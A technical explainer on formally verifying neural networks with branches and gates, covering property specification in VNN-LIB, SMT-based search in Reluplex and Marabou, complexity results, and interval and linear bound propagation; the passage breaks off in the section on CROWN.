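# Formal verification of large neural networks with parallel branches and gates

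## What is to be proved, and about what kind of model

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that a stated property holds for every input in a given set. Unlike a test, which checks a single input, a proof covers even the inputs in the set that nobody thought to try. Early work focused on small networks that steer machines. The field's oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, consists of networks that advise aircraft how to avoid a collision. Researchers later moved on to image classifiers and a few small text classifiers.

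Most proofs about neural networks come from two kinds of program. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a logical combination of arithmetic constraints can be satisfied, and a network translates quite directly into such constraints. Bound-propagation tools instead compute guaranteed upper and lower limits on the network's values, layer by layer. Both can prove useful properties of small networks, but they fail on networks far smaller than today's large language models. Large models also contain parallel paths, and parts that multiply one computed value by another, which cause separate difficulties even in a network with two neurons.

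### The network as a graph

A trained network performs fixed arithmetic, which can be drawn as a computation graph. Each node is an operation, such as multiplying by a matrix, and the edges carry values from one operation to the next and finally to the output. The parameters are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same for every input. Most are weights, which the network multiplies by, and the rest are mainly biases, which it adds. The activations are the values carried along the edges, which depend on the input.

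The simplest kind of neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function to the result. The verification literature mostly studies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If z is positive, the neuron is on and outputs z; if z is negative, the neuron is off and outputs zero. A network of these neurons is piecewise linear, with up to one linear piece for each combination of neurons on and off. Without the nonlinear function, the whole network would be a single linear function and easy to verify.

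In the simplest networks, the graph is a chain. Large models have branches, which are paths that leave the same point and later meet at a merge, where the graph adds, concatenates or multiplies their outputs. A residual connection computes x + g(x), where one branch copies x and the other computes a correction to it. Attention heads are small sub-networks that process the same text in parallel. In "the dog buried its bone", one head might link "its" to "dog" while another attends only to the preceding word, and the merge then combines their results. An ensemble is the simplest case of branching. For example, five classifiers might process the same image, with the last node averaging their scores.

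A gate is an operation by which one computed value scales, selects or blocks another. A multiplicative gate computes g(x) · v(x), with g(x) usually between 0 and 1, so g(x) = 0.1 lets through a tenth of v(x). Softmax attention is a gate with several inputs. It turns scores into positive weights that sum to one (scores of 2 and 0 become about 0.88 and 0.12) and uses them to average the values from different words. An expert router sends each word to a few sub-networks, called experts, and skips the rest. For example, it might use two of sixty-four experts for each word.

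Verification tools handle only part of this variety. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) left residual networks out of the standard they proposed in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*. Three years later, the field's annual contest included image classifiers with eight residual blocks and vision transformers with three attention heads, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The team that submitted the transformers cut them down to two or three layers to make verification tractable.

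Other models had to be rebuilt before they could enter the contest. One set of networks naturally has several parallel computation paths, but its proposer stacked them into one fully connected network because many tools accept only that form. The stacked network computes the same function, and its main drawback is the many zeros in its weight matrices. Another model, the "learned index", is a tree of networks that looks up database entries. The first network's prediction decides which second network runs, which is effectively expert routing. The tools could not handle this switch, so the proposers trained a single larger network to replace the tree, and a proof about that network does not apply to the tree itself.

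### A property and its negation

Write f for the function that the graph computes, X for a set of inputs and P for a condition on outputs. A property then has the form

> for every x in X, f(x) satisfies P.

A solver works on the opposite question:

> is there an x in X for which f(x) violates P?

Such an x is a counterexample. The answer SAT, for satisfiable, means that a counterexample exists and the property is false. UNSAT means that none exists and the property is proved. A tool reports "unknown" when its method finishes without deciding, for instance because its bounds were too loose, and a timeout means that it ran out of time. VNN-COMP awards ten points for a correct SAT or UNSAT answer, nothing for an unknown or a timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the guess has more than a 15 in 16 chance of being right.

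A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 contest, searches for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property with bounds alone, and returns "unknown" if that fails. Its design is sound but incomplete. SobolBox, another entry, samples the inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports UNSAT if no violation is possible within the range of outputs it has found. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The search may miss the true extremes, so an UNSAT result is some evidence that the property holds, but not a proof.

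A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has enough time, and it may need a lot. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives this as the reason why verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete. Ladner and colleagues report a trial of α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 contest, on 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them. On the worst of the six networks, it ran out of time on 14.33% of the questions, even though the networks had been trained specifically to be easy to certify.

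### Four things one might want to prove

A very small network is enough to show the main kinds of property. It has one input and two branches:

> y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x in [−1, 1].

For positive x, the left branch outputs x and the right branch outputs zero, while for negative x only the right branch is nonzero, and it outputs −x. The sum is therefore |x|, which never exceeds 1 on this set, so the property y ≤ 1.2 holds. A verifier starts from two branches that can each reach 1, and it can prove the property only if it accounts for the fact that they cannot both reach 1 for the same x.

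That property is an output range, meaning that inputs within certain limits give outputs within certain limits. Such properties usually come from people who know the application. In the aircraft networks of ACAS Xu, one of the original requirements is that if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". This restricts which advice the network selects, so it is similar to an output range. Demarchi and colleagues give an example that is a range, for a network that imitates a car's adaptive cruise control. Its inputs are the car's own speed, the relative speed of the car in front and the distance between them, and the property limits the acceleration it may suggest. The limits are −3 and 1 in their formula but −1 and 3 in their explanation of it. A prover can check either version, but the mathematics can't establish which one the engineer meant,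 and a proof of the wrong one is of very little use.

Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other property. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define it as the requirement that, for a chosen input x̂, every x with ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε satisfies ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ. Small changes to x̂ then cause only small changes to the output. For a classifier, the property usually requires the predicted class to stay the same for every input within ε of x̂. In the two-branch network, moving x by up to 0.1 from 0.5 moves y by up to 0.1, so the property holds there with ε = δ = 0.1. For images, ε commonly limits the change to each pixel. The contest uses ε = 1/255 for its vision transformers, which is one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Each proof covers only the neighbourhood of one input, so proofs for a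 hundred images leave the rest of the input space unverified.

The property to be proved may concern a value inside the network. An auditor who suspects that one branch carries unwanted behaviour may want to prove that the branch stays closed, meaning that for every x in X its output is zero, or at least smaller than some tolerance. In the example, the branch ReLU(−x) stays closed on [0, 1] but not on [−1, 1], where x = −0.5 is a counterexample. Whether a branch is closed therefore depends on the choice of X.

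Two graphs are equivalent if f(x) = g(x) for every x in X. The two-branch network, for example, is equivalent to a graph with a single absolute-value node. Engineers want such proofs after compressing a model or rearranging its operations to run faster. Exact equality is often too strict a requirement, so Cordeiro and colleagues also list weaker versions in which the outputs differ by at most ε or the top few predicted classes agree. Equivalence has an advantage over the other kinds of property when the two graphs differ only in how they arrange their operations. A solver can then sometimes decide equivalence from the structure alone, without reasoning about the values of the weights, and solvers already handle such cases for models with billions of parameters.

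### Writing it down in VNN-LIB

Most verifiers read two files. One holds the network in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a common format for trained models, and the other holds the property in VNN-LIB, a language that borrows its syntax from the one SMT solvers use. Take a classifier with two inputs and two classes that assigns the input (0.5, 0.2) to class 0. Robustness within ε = 0.1 looks like this in version 1.0:

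```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 0.4))
(assert (<= X_0 0.6))
(assert (>= X_1 0.1))
(assert (<= X_1 0.3))

(assert (>= Y_1 Y_0))
```

The X variables are the inputs and the Y variables are the scores of the two classes. The last line describes the failure, in which class 1 scores at least as high as class 0. The file as a whole therefore defines a counterexample, and UNSAT proves robustness. Whoever writes the file has to negate the property by hand, and getting the negation backwards produces a valid query about the wrong thing. The format is also verbose. For an image classifier with 792 inputs and ten classes, Cordeiro and colleagues put the file at a couple of thousand lines, although the property fits on one line of mathematics.

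Version 1.0 had more serious problems than length. It had no formal grammar, so different tools accepted different dialects. It also allowed only one network with one input and one output, so people who needed more added it to the network's graph. One team in the contest wanted a condition relating outputs to inputs, so it added a skip connection that carried the inputs to the output side. Another needed sines and cosines in its condition and added them to the network as extra nodes. In both cases the specification had become part of the model, so the verifier received a different file from the one that would run.

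Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced a successor in December 2025, and Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out its theory the following May. A query can now refer to several networks, to several inputs and outputs, and to values inside the graph. The closed-branch question about the two-branch network becomes possible to write, here without the line that states the version:

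```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [1])
  (declare-hidden N real [1] "relu_neg")
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (> N[0] 0.0))
```

Here `relu_neg` is the ONNX file's name for the output of the branch ReLU(−x), and UNSAT means that the branch stays closed on [0, 1]. A small drawback is that a query that refers to a hidden value by name can break when someone re-exports the model with new internal names. Roy and colleagues designed the rest of the language to avoid this problem.

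The new version has two declarations for comparing networks. `equal-to` marks two declared networks as the same file, which makes it possible to compare one network's behaviour on two different inputs, as in proving that a larger input never produces a smaller output. `isomorphic-to` marks two networks as having the same graph structure but possibly different weights, as is usually the case after retraining or rounding the weights to fewer digits. Either declaration lets a solver reuse results about one network when it works on the other.

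The types also matter because many solvers calculate as if the network used exact real numbers, whereas the deployed program uses floating-point numbers with limited precision, and the results can differ. An author who writes `real` in a 2.0 query permits this simplification and accepts that the proof may not cover the deployed program, while one who writes `float32` does not permit it. Tool builders adopted the standard quickly. At VNN-COMP 2026, every benchmark in the main track had a 2.0 version, and four in the extended track were available only in that version.

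### Why "harmless" is not yet a property

A prover needs X and P as mathematical objects. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* states that verifiers in general need a continuous set of input vectors and a set of output vectors that count as unsafe. The claim "this language model is harmless" defines neither set, so no prover can take it as input, even on a faster computer.

The inputs are the lesser difficulty. X could be all prompts of twenty tokens (words or pieces of words). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this set is well defined and has about 10^94 members, but it is discrete, and current verifiers are better suited to continuous regions. The usual solution is to draw boxes around the vectors into which the model converts the tokens. But a box also contains points that correspond to no text, and a violation at such a point harms nobody but still blocks the proof. Restricting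 X to prompts that people would realistically write does not help much because, as Cordeiro and colleagues observe, the inputs a network will meet in use have no precise definition in most cases. People use small regions around known examples instead.

The condition P is harder to define. Each run of a language model's graph outputs scores for the next token, so producing an answer takes many runs. Whether the answer does harm depends on what it means and who reads it. One option is to use a second network as a judge and define "harmless" as "the judge's score stays below a threshold". A prover could in principle handle this property, but the proof would inherit all the judge's mistakes, since any harmful text that scored below the threshold would count as harmless.

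The safeNLP benchmark shows what people can currently verify. Its sentences come from two collections, one of users asking whether they are talking to a machine and one of medical queries to chatbots. A language model converts each sentence and its generated variants to vectors, and the benchmark uses the smallest box that contains each group in a 30-dimensional space. The property to be proved is that a classifier assigns every point in the box to the right class. Such a classifier could screen the inputs of a larger system, but this one has one hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 4,000 parameters. The proof does not cover the language model that made the vectors, or any paraphrase whose vector falls outside the box.

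### Which kind of large

The number of parameters, the usual measure of a model's size, is a poor guide for verification, as a few entries from the overview by Ladner and colleagues show.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Image generators joined to a discriminator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
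| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | up to about 150,000 |

The lattice networks stack parallel paths, so a good part of their 67 million parameters are zeros. With only two varying inputs, the whole input set is a square that a verifier can cut into pieces. A true claim that a 67-million-parameter network has been verified may refer to a problem of this sort. In the VGG16 row, the model has the same 138 million parameters throughout, but some properties let a single pixel vary and others let all 150,528 input values vary, so the number of varying inputs depends on the property rather than the model.

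The number of activations is another separate count. A convolution applies the same few weights across an image, so 64 filters of three by three over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels need only 1,728 weights but produce about 3.2 million activations. A language model applies the same weights to every token, so a longer prompt means more activations but no more parameters. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) set out to split the weights of large networks across several graphics processors. They found that once the verifier began dividing the problem into cases, the memory bottleneck was the data it keeps for each neuron, not the weights.

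The most important count for a search is the number of unstable neurons, which are ReLU neurons that may be on or off within the input set. A wider input set tends to contain more of them. Their number also depends on how the network is written, even when the function it computes stays the same. A tool called ReluSplitter takes a network and a property and produces a second network that computes the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the property harder to prove.

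The two-branch network has four weights, one varying input and two unstable neurons, since both x and −x can take either sign on [−1, 1]. If the input set is narrowed to [0, 1], both neurons are stable and the network reduces to y = x, so y ≤ 1.2. On the full set there are four combinations of on and off to consider, although no x turns both neurons on. In general, n unstable neurons give 2ⁿ combinations to consider.

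## How an SMT solver searches a network, and why it stalls

An SMT solver combines a SAT solver with a theory solver. The SAT solver makes yes-or-no choices, such as "neuron 7 is on", and records which combinations have failed. The theory solver checks whether the arithmetic constraints can still be satisfied under the choices made so far. In a ReLU network, the arithmetic becomes linear once every unstable neuron has a fixed state, and linear problems are comparatively easy to solve. But there are so many combinations of states that most of the solver's design is aimed at ruling out many of them at once.

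### The network as a list of constraints

The solver has a variable for every value in the graph. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, give each ReLU neuron two variables, one for its value before the ReLU and one for its value after. For the two-branch network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), call these a and p in the left branch and b and q in the right branch. The property y ≤ 1.2 on [−1, 1] then gives the linear constraints

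> a = x,  b = −x,  y = p + q,  −1 ≤ x ≤ 1,  y > 1.2

where the last one is the negated property. Each ReLU adds a disjunction:

> (a ≥ 0 and p = a) or (a ≤ 0 and p = 0)
>
> (b ≥ 0 and q = b) or (b ≤ 0 and q = 0)

Larger networks produce the same kinds of constraint, with longer sums. A neuron with fifty inputs contributes one equation with fifty weighted terms and a constant. Parallel branches are also easy to encode, though they may make the search harder. A merge that adds two branches is one more linear equation, and a merge that concatenates them needs no equation because the next layer can refer to both sets of variables. A multiplicative gate can't be written directly as a linear equation, because it multiplies two variables and linear arithmetic allows multiplication only by constants.

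### Simplex and case splits

Without the disjunctions, the constraints form a linear program, and the simplex method can decide whether it has a solution. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable. Some variables are free, and the equations determine the rest from them. If a determined variable is outside its limits, simplex looks for a free variable in its equation that can still move in the direction needed to correct it. It then swaps the roles of the two variables, which is called a pivot, and corrects the value. This may push another variable outside its limits, so the process repeats. If every variable is within its limits, the current values are a solution. If a variable is outside its limits and no free variable in its equation can move to correct it, there is no solution.

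Reluplex extends this idea to the ReLUs. It lets a pair such as a and p temporarily violate the ReLU relation, then repairs the violation the same way it repairs a value outside its limits. Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on the same two-branch network by asking whether some x in [0, 1] gives a y in [0.5, 1]. (They say the network's output always equals its input, but by their own equations this holds only when the input isn't negative.)

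All the variables start at 0, so y is too low and the solver raises it to 0.5. The equation y = p + q now fails, so the solver raises p to 0.5. This violates the left ReLU, because a is still 0, so the solver raises a to 0.5. Then a = x forces x to 0.5, and b = −x forces b to −0.5. The right neuron is off because b is negative, so q = 0 is correct. Every constraint now holds, so the solver returns SAT with x = 0.5 without having split into cases.

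The query y > 1.2 on [−1, 1] has no solution, so no series of repairs can find one. Simplex alone finds no contradiction either, because without the ReLU constraints it can set p = 1 and q = 0.3 and satisfy all the linear equations. The solver therefore has to split, perhaps starting with the left neuron.

Suppose the left neuron is on. Then p = a = x, and x lies between 0 and 1, so b = −x lies between −1 and 0. The right neuron therefore outputs zero, and the output equation reduces to y = x. The query requires y above 1.2, but x is at most 1, so this case has no solution.

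Suppose instead that the left neuron is off. Then p = 0 and x lies between −1 and 0, so b lies between 0 and 1. The right neuron passes its input through, so y = −x, which again can't exceed 1. Neither case allows y to exceed 1.2, so the solver returns UNSAT, which proves the property y ≤ 1.2.

One split was enough for two neurons, because in each case the limits on b settled the right neuron without a further choice. The same thing happens in larger networks, where Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs tightened the limits enough to settle all the others. Their program also split on a neuron only after five attempts to repair it, so that the splits went to the neurons that kept needing repair.

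### Learned conflicts

When a case ends in a contradiction, the solver can often work out which splits caused it. Katz and colleagues give the example of a solver that is eight splits deep when it finds a contradiction that already followed from the fifth. It can undo splits eight, seven and six together, without trying their alternatives.

Solvers can also record the failed combination as a conflict, so that they don't try it again elsewhere in the search. If "neuron 3 on, neuron 7 off" is impossible whatever the other neurons do, recording it rules out a quarter of all on-off patterns. A conflict that involves k neurons rules out one pattern in 2ᵏ, so short conflicts help the most, and one that lists forty neurons barely narrows the search.

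A solver normally discards its conflicts when a query ends. This is wasteful if the next query is nearly the same, as when searching for the largest ε at which a classifier is still robust. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues reuse the conflicts in later queries. They prove that this is safe if the new query concerns the same network and its sets of inputs and forbidden outputs lie inside the old ones.

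In the two-branch network, the solver learned on [−1, 1] that y > 1.2 is impossible with the left neuron on. This remains true on the narrower range [0, 1] but is false on the wider range [−2, 2], where x = 1.5 gives y = 1.5. A solver that kept the old conflict on the wider range could "prove" a false property.

Elsaleh and colleagues added this to an existing verifier and tried it on three tasks: finding the largest safe ε, verifying a property piece by piece over the input set, and finding a minimal set of input features that determines a prediction. The best speedup was 1.9 times. Since each unstable neuron can double the search, that speedup lets the verifier handle about one more unstable neuron in the same time.

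### From Reluplex to NeuralSAT

A general-purpose SMT solver could in principle handle all of this without treating ReLUs specially. Katz and colleagues tested this on two of the ACAS Xu networks, with eight easy queries that each asked whether an output could reach a certain value. The answer to all eight was SAT. Each solver had four hours per query. Z3 and CVC4 solved none, and Yices and MathSAT solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial program for linear and integer optimisation, solved three in about a second each and ran out of time on the other five. Its logs showed that it had avoided case splits only on the three it solved. Reluplex solved all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds on each.

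In 2019 Katz and a larger team followed Reluplex with Marabou, the verifier that Elsaleh and colleagues extended with their conflicts. At each step, Marabou first computes limits on the neurons' values under the current choices. It splits on another neuron only if those limits neither rule out a counterexample under those choices nor lead to one.

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, goes further in the same direction. According to its developers' description in the report by Ladner and colleagues, it keeps the search scheme of modern SMT solvers such as Z3, including the learned conflicts. But for arithmetic it relies mainly on an abstraction that computes an outer estimate of the network's possible behavior, and it calls Gurobi when it needs to solve a linear program.

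We can follow the progress on the ACAS Xu networks. Each has five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. The designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of two further quantities, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The table gives some of the results Katz and colleagues reported in 2017.

| Property | Result | Total time | Case splits |
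|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | proved for 41 networks, timeout on 4 | 110 hours | 1,522,384 |
| Intruder directly ahead (first of two such properties): never "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 networks | 8 hours | 52,080 |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | proved for 1 network | 5 hours | 58,914 |
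| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | counterexample in 1 network | 11 hours | 116,697 |

The slowest proof for a single network took 50 hours. Another property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is far away, was false for 35 networks. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, and the researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable. The solver had correctly found a mistake in the property.

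At VNN-COMP 2026, each tool had 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu questions, or about six hours for the whole set. Three tools answered all 186. NeuralSAT answered 183, proving all 139 true properties but missing three of the 47 counterexamples.

Graphics processors account for only part of the improvement. A tool called nnenum, which ran on 64 ordinary processor cores, also proved all 139, although it was penalized on one other question. Case splits are still necessary. SuperSimple, which never splits, proved only 54.

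### Why few varying inputs help

Three hundred ReLUs allow 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Yet Reluplex needed only about 37,000 splits per network, on average, for the property in the first row of the table, partly because most patterns can't occur for any input.

Take a single layer of 50 ReLUs fed directly by five inputs. Each neuron switches between on and off where its weighted sum plus bias equals zero, which is a flat boundary (a hyperplane) through the five-dimensional input space. The boundaries cut the space into regions, and within each region every neuron has a fixed state and the layer is linear. A standard result in geometry limits the number of regions that n hyperplanes can create in d dimensions:

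> C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. For n = 50 and d = 5 the total is 2,369,936. The number of patterns on paper is 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵, so at most one pattern in 475 million can occur. The two-branch network is an even simpler case. Both of its neurons switch at x = 0, which divides the line into two regions, and that is why one split was enough.

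Deeper layers divide the regions again. For six layers of 50 neurons, raising the one-layer limit to the sixth power gives a limit of about 2 × 10³⁸ regions. That is still far too many to list, but it is smaller than the number of patterns by a factor of about 10⁵². The solver also doesn't have to visit every region, because it can close a case covering millions of them as soon as its bounds rule out a violation.

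The advantage disappears as the number of inputs grows. With 50 or more varying inputs, the formula for 50 neurons gives the full 2⁵⁰, so geometry no longer rules out any combination of neuron states. An image with 3,072 input values far exceeds that threshold. Robustness proofs for images are feasible mainly because ε is so small that most neurons never switch within the input set.

When a network has few inputs, a solver can also split the input set instead of the neurons. Cutting each of five input ranges into ten parts makes 100,000 small boxes, and most neurons are stable within a small box. Splitting every range is infeasible with 3,072 inputs, because cutting each range just once makes 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

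### What the hardness results establish

Katz and colleagues prove that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Membership in NP is fairly easy to show, because a linear program can check the on-off pattern of a counterexample in polynomial time. Proving NP-hardness requires showing that a ReLU network can express a problem already known to be hard, usually 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them.

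The SAT ReLU benchmark, which Edoardo Manino built for VNN-COMP, uses a construction of this kind. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons, and two outputs. The following choice of formulas fits those counts. Each input ranges over [0, 1], with 1 meaning true. The example clause becomes the neuron

> ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃)

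which, for inputs of 0 or 1, outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The first output is y₁ = 1 − (the sum of all c clause neurons), so y₁ ≥ 1 means that every clause holds.

This isn't quite enough, because the inputs are real numbers. If every input is ½, the three terms of any clause add up to 1.5, every clause neuron outputs zero, and even a contradictory formula appears satisfied. The other 2v neurons prevent this. Each variable gets two of them, in the combination

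> ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The second output y₂ adds these up, so y₂ ≤ 0 forces every input to be 0 or 1. An input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 is then exactly a satisfying assignment. A complete verifier that always finished in polynomial time would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time too, and with it every other problem in NP.

For the contest, Manino generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas with up to 100 variables each. They are meant to catch faulty verifiers, since the right answers are known in advance.

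The theorem is about the worst case, so although anyone is very unlikely to find a method that is fast on every network, networks trained for a practical task such as advising pilots may be easier, because they were not built to encode a logical formula. SAT is also NP-complete, yet SAT solvers are routinely fast on large formulas from industry, and Katz and colleagues expected verification to benefit in a similar way. The theorem's construction also needs one varying input for each variable of the formula. With five inputs and one hidden layer, the number of regions grows only as the fifth power of the number of neurons, so one could check them all in polynomial time. None of this guarantees that a particular trained network is easy to verify, and one has to run the solver to find out.

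Other architectures are harder to verify in the worst case. A graph neural network takes a graph, such as a power grid, as input and updates each node's values using those of its neighbours. One might want to prove that it classifies every power plant with over a thousand users as essential. Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025) study such networks with limited-precision arithmetic in *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*.

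If each node can also use a sum over the whole graph, verification is complete for NEXPTIME or its complement, depending on the question. Such problems are provably outside NP, so they have no polynomial-time method even if 3-SAT has one. Without the global sum, earlier work places the problem in PSPACE, which probably lies between NP and NEXPTIME. The problem is this hard largely because the input graph is allowed to be any size. If the number of nodes is limited, the search for a counterexample is NP-complete again.

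*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that verification is undecidable for transformers, the architecture behind large language models. This means that no program can answer every such question correctly, however long it runs. The paper also notes that a transformer that writes out intermediate steps can carry out any computation. Such results require inputs or intermediate steps of unlimited length. If a model has a finite vocabulary and a limit on the length of its input and intermediate steps, the problem is decidable, because a verifier could in principle run the model on every possible input. In practice, there are far too many inputs to do this.

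Undecidability doesn't rule out success on particular cases either. Jiang and colleagues work with C-RASP, a small programming language intended to capture what transformers can compute. It is undecidable in general whether a C-RASP program accepts only trivial sets of strings. They nevertheless translated C-RASP programs, including one that recognises balanced brackets, into a form that existing SMT-based tools can check. Finding and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds for each of their benchmarks. These proofs are about the small programs, though, and don't directly verify the weights of a trained transformer.

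### What uses up the time

Case splits are the best-known reason for a stall, and *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?* (Baheri and Laguna Peralta, 2026) shows how early they can stall a solver. The paper tests Z3 on ten Fourier neural operators, networks that replace slow physics simulations. These ten predict how the concentration of a substance changes as it drifts, spreads and decays around a ring of 8, 16 or 32 grid points.

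The models have between 85 and 117 parameters, which is tiny even for verification. Each hidden layer has two parallel branches: one works on the frequencies in the signal, and the other bypasses that step. Both branches are linear once training has fixed the weights and the grid, so the researchers could merge them exactly into a single matrix.

One property was that smooth, positive inputs never produce a negative concentration. Six of the models contain no ReLUs. Z3 proved the property for two of them (in 0.1 and 2.3 seconds) and found counterexamples for the other four. The remaining four models have one layer of ReLUs. Z3 found a counterexample for one and timed out on the other three. The researchers attribute the timeouts to case splits. On the smallest grid, a model with this layer has 16 ReLU neurons and at most 65,536 on/off patterns.

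The researchers conclude that exact proofs are currently practical only for small linear models. Their experiment doesn't quite test this, because it never gave Z3 a true property of a ReLU model to prove. A simple gradient search found violations of the first property in all four ReLU models. The second property, that the total amount of the substance doesn't grow by more than a small tolerance, was false for all ten models. The experiment does show that Z3 can fail to find counterexamples that a local search finds with little compute.

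Each case also takes computation to check, because the solver has to work through a linear problem that covers the whole network. Katz and colleagues mention that a large network can require millions of pivots. In the Fourier models, the number of terms per layer grows with the square of both the grid size and the width. Baheri and Laguna Peralta estimate that a production model would need matrices of at least 4,096 by 4,096, or nearly 17 million entries each, which is far beyond what their encoding can handle. Choosing better splits would not make those matrices smaller.

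They also tried a simpler encoding that replaces the frequency branch with a constant. With it, Z3 proved positivity for eight models of up to 3,249 parameters in about two seconds or less. But the constant removes the branch's dependence on the input, so these proofs apply to a different network. The encoding also produced four counterexamples to the other property, one of which did not hold on the original model.

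Some operations remain nonlinear even after the solver has split on every neuron. Suppose that a gate multiplies ReLU(x) by ReLU(x + 1). For positive x, both neurons are on and the product is x² + x. The exponentials that attention uses to compute its weights cause the same problem. The solver must then either use a much slower theory of nonlinear arithmetic or replace the operation with a relaxation.

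The last cause is that SMT solvers traditionally calculate with exact fractions, so that rounding can't produce a false proof. According to Katz and colleagues, this makes the solver slower by a factor of ten or more, because the numerators and denominators can become enormous. They used floating-point arithmetic instead, which meant giving up a strict guarantee of soundness.

Proving something about the program that actually runs is even harder, because the solver must reproduce the rounding of every operation. Solvers commonly turn each addition and multiplication into a circuit of logic gates acting on individual bits. One 32-bit multiplication can take thousands of gates, and the network performs at least one multiplication for nearly every weight.

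Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested how well this approach works in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 verification problems written as self-contained C programs. The problems range from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and include 96 networks of the SAT ReLU type. The researchers established the correct answer to each problem beforehand, for instance by construction or by trying every possible input. They ran eight leading software verifiers, using the settings their developers had chosen for the 2024 software verification competition.

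On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the problems, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest. More than one in five of their verdicts were wrong. The verifiers could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

One possible explanation was that the tools lacked definitions for mathematical functions such as tanh, which C programs take from an external library. Manino and colleagues supplied code for these functions and saw only minor improvements. Even matrix multiplication, the most basic operation in a network, is hard to verify at this level. In earlier work that they cite, software verifiers could not prove that two ways of multiplying matrices give the same result when the inputs were larger than 10 × 10 × 10.

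## Bound propagation with case splits on GPUs

The leading verifiers today mainly compute bounds on the network's values, and split into cases only when those bounds fail to settle the question. Computing bounds is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very fast, so a verifier can work on thousands of cases at once. α,β-CROWN, which first won VNN-COMP in 2021 and won again in 2026, is named for its parts: CROWN computes the bounds, α tightens them, and β brings in the case splits.

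### Intervals

Suppose that every input to a linear layer y = Wx + b lies between known limits, l ≤ x ≤ u. Let W⁺ be W with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ be W with its positive entries set to zero. The outputs then lie between

> W⁺l + W⁻u + b  and  W⁺u + W⁻l + b

because a positive weight contributes least when its input is lowest, and a negative weight when its input is highest. A ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Repeating these two steps from the first layer to the last costs little more than running the network twice.

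The limits are often too wide to be useful. Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate this with the sum and the difference of two inputs, and adding a ReLU to each gives a small network to work with:

> p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  y = p + q,  with x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1].

The true maximum of y is 2. The function is convex, so it peaks at a corner of the square, and the corners give 2, 2, 0 and 0. Suppose we want to prove y ≤ 2.5. Interval arithmetic puts both sums in [−2, 2], so p and q each lie in [0, 2] and y in [0, 4], which is too loose to prove the bound. Because it bounds p and q separately, it allows both to be 2 at once, although p = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and q = 2 requires x₂ = −1. These errors compound across layers, and the intervals can widen exponentially with depth.

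### One line above each ReLU and one below

CROWN avoids much of this loss by bounding the output with linear functions of the input, so a +x₂ term in one place can cancel a −x₂ term in another. Unstable ReLUs need a relaxation, but linear layers don't, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear.

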